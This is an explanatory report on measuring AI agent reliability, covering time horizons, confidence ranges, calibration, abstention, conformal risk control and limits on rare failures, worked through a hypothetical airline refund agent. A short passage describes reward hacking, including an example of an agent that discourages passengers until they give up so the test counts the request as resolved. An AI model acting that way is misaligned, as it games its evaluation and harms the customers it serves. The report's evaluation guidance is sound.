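Performance can also be measured by how hard a task can be before an agent's success rate drops to a given level. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced one such measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model typically completes a two-hour task in much less than two hours, because agents are several times faster than people on most tasks they complete.

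METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

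Here α reflects the model's ability and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons are the task durations at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 per cent.

An agent at its 50 per cent horizon could be erratic, consistent or somewhere in between. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

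In the 2025 study, the 80 per cent horizons were about five times shorter than the 50 per cent ones. METR publishes no 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and an 80 per cent horizon of two hours, the formula gives a 99 per cent horizon of about three minutes, but that number comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. The assumed shape affects even the 80 per cent figure. METR (2026) concedes that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80 per cent horizon. The refund agent's limit of 1 serious failure in 500 requests is much stricter than anything these curves can verify.

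The tasks are also now too easy to measure the best models precisely. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

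METR responded in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

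The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question what the horizons measure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and let the data determine how human time relates to difficulty for an AI. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. Their curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's type of curve on all twelve scores. Many refund requests probably take staff between 2 and 30 minutes. If the finding carries over from software tasks, staff time is a poor guide to which of them will be hard for the agent.

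Other analysts have found the trend more certain than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) had already found that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Forecasting is harder still, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* presents four statistical models that fit the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future. The airline doesn't need to know which model is right, because it is deciding about one release of one agent.

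### Comparison with paid professionals

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score most of them automatically. Ordinary work is messier, and METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary work. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work on real paid freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5 per cent, but newer models have since replaced those tested, so the score is a poor guide to current agents. The index is also an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent that did a project well would do it well again.

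Employers may judge work by a different standard than freelance clients do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them lead its index of AI capabilities.

Reliability seems to suffer particularly in messy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. By Naam's ratios, the horizon on the companies' own research tasks was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours is reconstructed from another index and the tasks differ, but a large gap would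 remain even if the reconstruction were ten times too high.

A refund request is simpler than a research task and has clearer rules, so the refund agent may well do better than these results suggest. The manager can only find out by testing it on the airline's own requests.

### An error range for repeated runs

Suppose the software company had tested 200 requests five times each and again counted 970 successes in 1,000 runs. The usual 95 per cent range for a success rate p over n independent trials is

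p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.97 and n at 1,000, this gives 97 per cent plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. That margin would be right for 1,000 unrelated requests, but runs of the same request tend to turn out alike. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent, with chances of success that depended only on the model and the length of the task.

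The tester can correct this by treating each request as one observation. The tester averages the five runs of each request, takes the standard deviation of the 200 averages, divides it by the square root of 200 and multiplies by 1.96. Suppose 190 requests succeeded every time, five failed every time and five failed in one run each. The standard deviation is then about 0.159 and the range is plus or minus 2.2 points, twice as wide as before. The 1,000 runs gave only as much precision as about 230 separate requests run once each.

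The choice of range could decide the purchase. The company's claim allows minor failures in 5 per cent of requests and serious ones in 0.2 per cent, so the agent must succeed at least 94.8 per cent of the time. The narrow range starts at 95.9 per cent, comfortably above that minimum, but the correct range starts at 94.8 per cent, which leaves no margin.

Different requests can also resemble each other. If 40 of them came from passengers on the same cancelled flight, the tester should count all 40 as one observation. METR's tasks fall into 79 families. It calculates its ranges by repeatedly redrawing families, tasks and runs at random to see how much the result changes.

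New requests therefore improve the estimate of the average success rate more than repeats do, but only repeats can show consistency. A reasonable compromise for the airline would be to run 1,000 different requests once each, then run a random 200 of them four more times.

Such a range doesn't cover changes to the agent itself. When METR moved five models to new testing software, two scored significantly lower on the same tasks, apparently because they were sensitive to the scaffold and its instructions.

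### Wrong answer keys and AI judges

All these calculations depend on correct marking. The Princeton team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. All the agents were markedly more accurate on the clean tasks than on the full set. Their confidence ratings also looked better, since an agent that is sure of a correct answer seems overconfident when the key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, probably because a wrong key can cause the same correct answer to be marked wrong every time.

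The airline's answer key is what its staff decided in the past, and staff make mistakes. If they got 20 of the 1,000 test requests wrong and the agent got those 20 right, then 20 of its 30 recorded failures are really successes, and its true score is 99 per cent. The recorded score can also be too high, because an agent that repeats a common staff mistake is marked correct.

Someone who knows the fare rules should therefore review all 30 disagreements, without knowing which decision was the agent's. They should also review a random sample of the 970 agreements. Reviewing the disagreements alone can only raise the agent's score, so a supplier might prefer to review only those.

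Staff decisions can't serve as a key for everything, such as whether the agent explained a refusal accurately. Testers often give this kind of marking to another language model. Suppose the judge approves all the good work and half of the bad. An agent that is right 94 per cent of the time would then score 97 per cent, and its true failure rate would be double the measured one. If the tester knows how often the judge errs, they can correct the score:

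true rate = (measured rate − share of bad work approved) / (share of good work approved − share of bad work approved)

In this example, that is (0.97 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.94.

The share of bad work that the judge approves is hard to measure. Cao and colleagues had people check the violations that their AI judge reported, which catches false alarms but not violations that the judge missed. Reading a random sample of approved cases would help, but if 6 per cent of the agent's work is bad, 100 cases contain only about six bad ones. The tester can learn more by mixing in a few hundred decisions known to be wrong in the ways that matter to the airline, and counting how many the judge approves.

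An agent can also score well on a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its runs for this using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before it finalises the scores. If a test counted a refund request as resolved whenever the passenger stopped writing, a refund agent could score well by sending replies so discouraging that people gave up.

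## Check whether the agent knows when it is likely to be wrong

The refund agent's 97 per cent is an average over a thousand requests, so it is little help in judging whether the request that has just arrived is a routine cancellation or one of the 3 in 100 that the agent will get wrong. If the agent attached a confidence score to each decision, and the scores tended to be lower for wrong decisions, the airline could let it handle the high-scoring requests and send the rest to staff. The software company could then promise an error rate well below 3 per cent for the requests the agent handles. Abstention means declining to act, or passing the case to a person, when success is doubtful.

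Developers mostly get confidence scores in one of three ways. They ask the model to state a percentage, read off the probabilities it assigned to the words it chose, or run the same request several times and see how often the answers agree. Whichever method they use, someone still has to test whether the score predicts when the model is wrong.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

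Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. An agent that is 80 per cent confident about each of 100 requests should get about 80 of them right. To measure this, a tester sorts the decisions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's success rate with its average confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions n_b in each bin out of N in all:

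calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Discrimination is how well the score separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve shows the shares of successes and of failures that the tester would accept at each possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means that every success scores higher than every failure, and 0.5 means that the score separates them no better than chance.

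The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still unable to tell its failures from its successes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence in every answer. The refund agent could do the same by reporting 97 per cent for every request. Compare it with an agent that reports 100 per cent for 900 requests and gets them all right, then reports 70 per cent for the other 100 and gets 70 right:

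| | 97 per cent for every request | 100 or 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 requests | 30 | 30 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Brier score | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Errors left after sending the 100 least certain requests to staff | about 27 | 0 |

The first agent is equally confident about every request, so the airline would have to pick 100 at random. Its Brier score still looks excellent, and not much worse than the other agent's, because failures are rare. A supplier who quotes only a low Brier score or a low calibration error hasn't shown that the agent's confidence helps to choose cases.

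Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. If decisions made with 90 per cent confidence are right 60 per cent of the time, the airline can read 90 as 60. But this doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same.

### How well agents predict their own failures

Coding agents have done badly at predicting when they are wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks, with a second copy of each model reviewing the finished work and estimating the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 per cent, but it succeeded on only 35 per cent of the tasks. The equivalent figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates also barely distinguished correct work from failures, with an AUROC between 0.51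 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Recalibrating GPT's estimates cut their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but made them no better at identifying the failures.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised Claude's AUROC over all the tasks from 0.55 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. One patch that failed had added a field to a search function. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still drop the field and gave it 25 per cent.

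Research agents have done much better, at least once they finish. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models to state their confidence at every step while they searched the web for answers to hard questions. Confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and the agents were 77 per cent confident on average although only 31 per cent of the runs would succeed. This is probably because their earlier confidence often concerned a line of search they later abandoned. On tasks in a command-line environment, where they changed direction less often, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78.

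A research agent can finish its answer, report low confidence and start again, but the refund agent's last step is a payment, which is much harder to take back. The airline should therefore collect the confidence score after the agent has looked up the booking and the fare rules but before it pays. The score should also predict whether the whole task will succeed, rather than whether the next step is correct. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues for measuring confidence this way at each step, because several different next steps may be acceptable.

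A separate program may judge an agent's chances of success better than the agent does. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple model on signals from an agent's whole run, which improved both calibration and discrimination on eight benchmarks. But results differ so much between kinds of work that the airline has to measure discrimination on its own requests.

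### Accepting some requests and passing on the rest

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the system's confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

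When a model's confidence scores only weakly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, filtering out errors also discards many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25 per cent of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of its correct answers. The loss was still about 28 per cent at an AUROC of 0.85, and became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Published AUROCs for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

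Suppose the software company fixes a threshold using old data and then runs the refund agent on 1,000 new requests. The agent accepts 700 and gets 7 of them wrong, so the selective risk is 1 per cent. If it had picked 700 at random and made errors at its usual rate, it would have got about 21 wrong. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit is the error rate r at which 700 requests would produce seven errors or fewer only 5 per cent of the time:

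Σ C(700, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)⁷⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to 7

This gives an r of about 1.9 per cent, or about 130 errors a month among 7,000 accepted requests. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the same calculation, the Clopper-Pearson limit, to AI judges that may decline to give a verdict. The judges' observed error rates stayed within the target in every configuration tested.

In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that could escalate doubtful decisions made 251 decisions itself, 69 per cent of the total, and 250 were valid. Even if those decisions were independent, one error in 251 would still give an upper limit of about 1.9 per cent on its error rate, the same as the refund agent's. Raising the agent's threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 cut the share of decisions it made itself to 44 per cent.

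The refund limit is valid only if the company fixed the threshold before the test. If it had tried 20 thresholds on the same 1,000 requests and reported the one with the lowest limit, its choice would have depended partly on luck. Each limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of falling below the true rate. With 20 independent limits, the chance that at least one is too low could reach 64 per cent, and picking the lowest makes the company more likely to select one of those. Limits computed from overlapping requests are not independent, so the real figure would be smaller, but the 5 per cent guarantee would no longer hold.

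The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of requests and measure the errors on another. The company could also divide the 5 per cent among the 20 thresholds, allowing each a 0.25 per cent chance of failure. The limit for 7 errors in 700 then rises from 1.9 to about 2.6 per cent. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets thresholds with Learn-then-Test, which corrects for multiple tests in a similar way.

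### What the rejected requests cost

The 300 rejected requests go to staff. If the agent would have got 30 of the 1,000 requests wrong, the rejected ones contain 23 errors and 277 correct decisions, so staff redo twelve correct decisions for every error they catch. Staff handle 3,000 rejected requests a month. At ten minutes each and $30 an hour, the airline spends $15,000 to prevent at most 230 errors, or about $65 per error. That is worth spending to prevent a serious failure that costs $200, but not a minor one that costs $5.

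The agent should therefore consider how much harm an error would do, as well as how likely it is, when deciding whether to abstain. *CASEL* (2026) ranks a tool-using agent's actions by the estimated probability of error multiplied by the estimated harm. Compared with ranking by uncertainty alone, this halved the loss from the actions the agent executed directly, averaged over different levels of coverage. With this method, the airline would let the agent take more chances with a €10 seat fee than with cancelling a family's flights.

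Handing requests to staff also makes passengers wait longer. If the agent is less sure about requests in clumsy English, the passengers who make them will wait every time, and neither coverage nor selective risk will show it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts with the promised error rate and works back to a threshold. Suppose the refund agent assigns a probability to each of three decisions: pay in full, pay in part or refuse. The standard procedure, which *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) sets out, then goes as follows:

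1. Collect a calibration set of past requests with known correct decisions, kept apart from the data used to build the agent. Say there are 999.
2. Give each request a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the agent assigned to the correct decision. A high score means that the agent considered the correct decision unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from low to high. To allow a miss rate of α with n requests, take the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. For α of 5 per cent, this is the 950th.
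4. For a new request, score each of the three decisions and keep those at or below the threshold.

The correct decision will be among those kept at least 95 per cent of the time, provided the requests are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them, including the new one, wouldn't change the probabilities. The new request's score is then equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, and 950 of those are within the threshold. This holds however poor the model is, because a poor model just leaves more decisions in the set.

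The 95 per cent guarantee applies to all requests taken together, so an agent that acts whenever only one decision remains can be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time when it acts. Suppose 700 of 1,000 requests leave a single decision and 50 of those decisions are wrong, while the other 300 each leave several decisions, including the correct one. The correct decision remains for 95 per cent of all requests, as guaranteed, but the agent is wrong on about 7 per cent of those it acts on. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims instead to control the error rate among accepted answers.

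### Conformal risk control on an agent

Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of loss, provided the loss has an upper bound and never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use it to guard an agent that operates a phone. A separate model gives each proposed tap or swipe a risk score between 0 and 1, and the agent goes ahead only if the score is no higher than a threshold τ. The loss is 1 if the agent executes a harmful action and 0 otherwise. The method picks the highest τ for which

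(harmful actions executed in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration actions and α at 1 per cent, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. The method allows for the next action being harmful too, which would make ten in 1,000. *ReCIRC* (2026) notes that the bound is nearly tight under mild conditions. In this example, the expected rate of harmful actions let through would then be between 0.8 and 1 per cent, so the guarantee restricts the agent's autonomy little more than the 1 per cent limit requires.

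Feng and colleagues describe the guarantee as keeping harmful actions below 1 per cent of autonomous actions, but their formula divides by all proposed actions. If the guard lets half of the proposed actions through, as many as 2 per cent of the executed actions could be harmful on average. The rate among executed actions is harder to control because tightening the threshold can raise it, by removing harmless actions faster than harmful ones. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) develops a method for controlling this rate.

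These promises are also averages over cases. Suppose group bookings make up a tenth of refund requests. The agent could be wrong on 41 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest, and still have an average error rate of 5 per cent. The standard promises also average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that does worse than α. The Clopper-Pearson limit instead applies to the one threshold that the company tested.

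Future cases also have to resemble past ones. A new fare rule breaks this assumption, as does a fraudster who learns which wording makes the agent confident. Pan and colleagues add that dependence between successive cases undermines exchangeability in live data. The phone agent's guard can give more weight to calibration data from the apps people now use most, which helps when the mix of cases changes but not when a new kind of case appears.

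The phone experiments included 150 tasks built around harmful actions. Feng and colleagues wrote these tasks independently of the calibration data, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them. The guarded agent responded correctly 80 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for AutoGLM, a phone agent without the guard. But its harm rate was higher, at 4.4 per cent compared with AutoGLM's 3.6 per cent.

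### How much these methods let a system do

The share of work that a system can accept under a given limit varies enormously with the task. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested language models on eight sets of questions, with error targets from 5 to 30 per cent. The risk stayed within the target in all 480 runs, but sometimes only because the system refused to answer anything:

| Target error rate | School mathematics (GSM8K): answered / wrong | Medical exam questions (MedQA): answered / wrong |
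|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 71.7 / 2.6 per cent | no valid threshold |
| 10 per cent | 94.4 / 3.8 per cent | no valid threshold |
| 15 per cent | 99.0 / 5.0 per cent | 29.4 / 11.4 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 99.5 / 5.0 per cent | 39.4 / 11.4 per cent |

A strict target can also fail for lack of data. When its average loss, weighted by consequences, was limited to 1.5 per cent, the agent in *CASEL* executed 69 per cent of its actions directly, and its true loss was about 0.5 per cent. With a limit of 1.4 per cent, it executed 62 per cent directly. Below 1.4 per cent, the method could certify nothing, because the margin it adds for sampling error was about 1 percentage point. The refund agent has the same difficulty with serious failures, which the airline limits to 1 in 500. Even if none of its seven errors was serious, 700 requests would put the upper limit on its rate of serious failures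 at about 0.4 per cent, twice what the airline permits.

### Showing the confidence to people

Instead of enforcing a threshold, the airline could show staff the agent's confidence and let them decide which refunds to check. Experiments give this approach only mixed support.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with an AI that was right on half of them. Some participants saw no indication of the AI's uncertainty, while others saw it marked for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Participants' accuracy was 66 per cent without the markings and 62 to 65 per cent with them, not a significant difference. However, marking individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent, and people who saw uncertainty for each step opened the AI's links on 32 per cent of questions instead of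 56. The model's uncertainty scores were probably overconfident, so the results reflect the quality of the scores as well as how they were displayed.

Better confidence scores may not be enough to improve people's decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which showing confidence didn't improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, without making their decisions more accurate. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) reports a study in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. One explanation is that people have information the AI lacks, so a score calibrated only to the AI's information may not fit the decision they face.

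Other ways of showing a model's uncertainty have worked better. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is unsure, than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's accuracy.

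People can also learn to read a misleading confidence score if they quickly find out whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was correct, using only its stated confidence, and were told the answer after each judgement. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 87 per cent in the last ten. When high confidence signalled a wrong answer, 44 per cent of participants never learned to use it. Refund staff rarely get such quick feedback. They may hear of a wrong decision weeks later, when a passenger complains, or not at all. The airline could mix requests with known answers into their queue and tell them at once whether they were right to follow the agent.

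## Put a limit on rare and severe failures

The refund agent stranded nobody in the software company's 1,000 test requests. The airline permits at most one stranded family in 100,000 requests, but an agent that stranded one in every 2,000 would still have a 61 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 requests without stranding anyone. To judge how reliable an agent with a clean record is, the manager has to work out which failure rates the record makes implausible.

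### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent fails in a share r of requests and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is then (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates ln(1 − r) is nearly −r, so r is about 3/n. A thousand clean tests therefore put the limit at 0.3 per cent. The same equation gives the number of clean tests needed to support a permitted rate, and a similar one covers tests in which a failure or two turns up:

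| Failures seen | Tests for minor failures (5 per cent) | Tests for serious failures (1 in 500) | Tests for severe failures (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,497 | 299,572 |
| 1 | 93 | 2,371 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | 124 | about 3,150 | about 630,000 |

The refund agent already meets its limit for minor failures, because 30 errors in 1,000 different requests put the upper bound on its error rate at about 4 per cent. If none of the 30 was serious, another 497 tests without a serious failure would support the limit of 1 in 500. Supporting the limit for severe failures would take 299,572 tests without one, which is as many requests as the airline receives in 30 months. Even if the agent caused no severe failure in the six months that the company's claim covers, the upper bound would be 1 in 20,000, five times the permitted rate.

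The usual formula for the range around a success rate doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives a range of zero width, as if 1,000 clean tests had proved the agent perfect. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reject such approximations because they behave erratically when the failure rate is near zero. Their procedure for testing control software that a buyer can't look inside, *CORE-RL*, uses the exact Clopper-Pearson limit, which reduces to the equation above when there are no failures.

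That limit requires independent tests, so GS and colleagues start each run from a freshly drawn state and reset the simulator between runs. The refund agent's testers would have to clear its memory and restore the booking database after every request. GS and colleagues also count a run as a failure if the software gives up before finishing the task, because otherwise it could appear safe just by quitting early. The airline guards against the same problem by requiring the agent to resolve a minimum share of requests itself.

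### What one failure does

A single failure raises the number of tests needed to support the same limit by more than half. If the software company ran 1,497 tests and saw one serious failure, the upper limit would be about 1 in 316 instead of 1 in 500. For severe failures, one failure would extend the 30 months to 47.

The manager should agree beforehand on the number of tests and the number of failures allowed. If the company plans 1,497 tests, but after one failure carries on to 2,371 and accepts the agent if there are no more failures, a bad agent gets two chances to pass. An agent that fails at exactly 1 in 500 would pass 7.6 per cent of the time under this plan instead of 5 per cent. If the company repairs the agent after a failure, the earlier tests no longer count, because they were of a different agent.

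A strict test also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true rate of 1 serious failure in 1,000 fails half as often as the airline allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 1,497 tests without a serious failure. Allowing two failures in 3,150 tests raises its chance of passing to 39 per cent. To be reasonably sure of passing, the software company therefore needs either an agent that fails much less often than the limit allows or many more tests.

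### Rates too low to test

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Software that met this target would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testing until one failure occurred would typically take more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini also argued in 1993 that demonstrating very small failure probabilities takes an impractical number of trials.

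Tracking how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then projecting the trend forward, can also be impractical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six experimental programs. Finding the last bug that the projection required would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The argument is weaker for a system that works slowly and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if software receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough even for the billion-to-one target. The refund agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer. The software company could run hundreds of copies at once and test them on 300,000 simulated requests in far less than 30 months.

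But somebody has to supply those requests and mark the results, and the requests can't be near-copies of the original 1,000. At $5 of staff time per decision, marking costs about $1.5 million. A program could cheaply check for some severe failures, such as cancelling a booking that the passenger never mentioned, but it would find only the kinds its author had thought of.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, the distance at which 3/n equals that death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

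That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. A fleet with a death rate 20 per cent below the human one would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it was safer. If its death rate were only 5 per cent lower, it would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not settle the question of deaths before the cars went on sale.

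### Waymo's crash record

Ten years later, one company has driven about that far. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent fewer |
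| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent fewer |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars had about three crashes in the most severe category, where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper limit for three events is 7.75, and even at that limit the rate would be less than a seventh of the human rate. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the data and uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, supports the same conclusion.

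The record can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries. Even if none of its crashes had been fatal, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for the national death rate. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million, regardless of fault. The comparison would therefore count a death like the one in Dallas in August 2026, when another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo car (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*).

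The figures also exclude motorways, and the cities get no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The miles come from many software releases, so they reflect Waymo's service over the years better than its latest version. Waymo says it uses a separate process to decide whether a release is safe enough before the cars go out, then uses the crash record to check that process. The airline would be in the same position with severe failures, because its own traffic could confirm the limit only after it had relied on the agent for two and a half years.

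### Prior knowledge

Counting clean tests ignores everything else known about the agent. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineers' mailing list by someone who co-wrote a later study of Kalra and Paddock's problem, argues that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it drives. The better question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

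Conservative Bayesian inference answers this while assuming as little as possible. Suppose the manager is 90 per cent sure, before any testing, that the agent's severe failure rate is at most 1 in a million. The method assumes the worst about everything this leaves open. If the manager is right, the rate is exactly 1 in a million. If the manager is wrong, it is only just above the permitted 1 in 100,000, where it is hardest to detect. After n clean tests, the odds that the agent meets the limit are

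(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.999999 / 0.99999)ⁿ

These odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent, after about 83,000 clean tests, or just over eight months of traffic instead of 30 months. If the manager starts out only 80 per cent sure, it takes about 173,000 tests. At 50 per cent it takes 327,000, which is more than the method that uses no prior knowledge requires. The result is also a degree of belief about the agent, whereas a confidence limit describes how often the testing method gives a wrong result.

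The mailing-list post also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence. The manager would need a good reason for the 90 per cent, such as a payment system that blocks most of the ways to cause a severe failure. The software company's optimism isn't a good reason. The test results aren't either, because they would then be counted twice.

### Deliberate stress

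Testers can also concentrate on the requests most likely to go badly. Suppose that severe failures can happen only when the agent changes a group booking, and that 1 request in 100 asks for such a change. The agent can then fail severely on 1 in 1,000 of those requests and still meet the overall limit, so testers need 2,995 group-booking tests without a severe failure instead of 299,572 on ordinary traffic.

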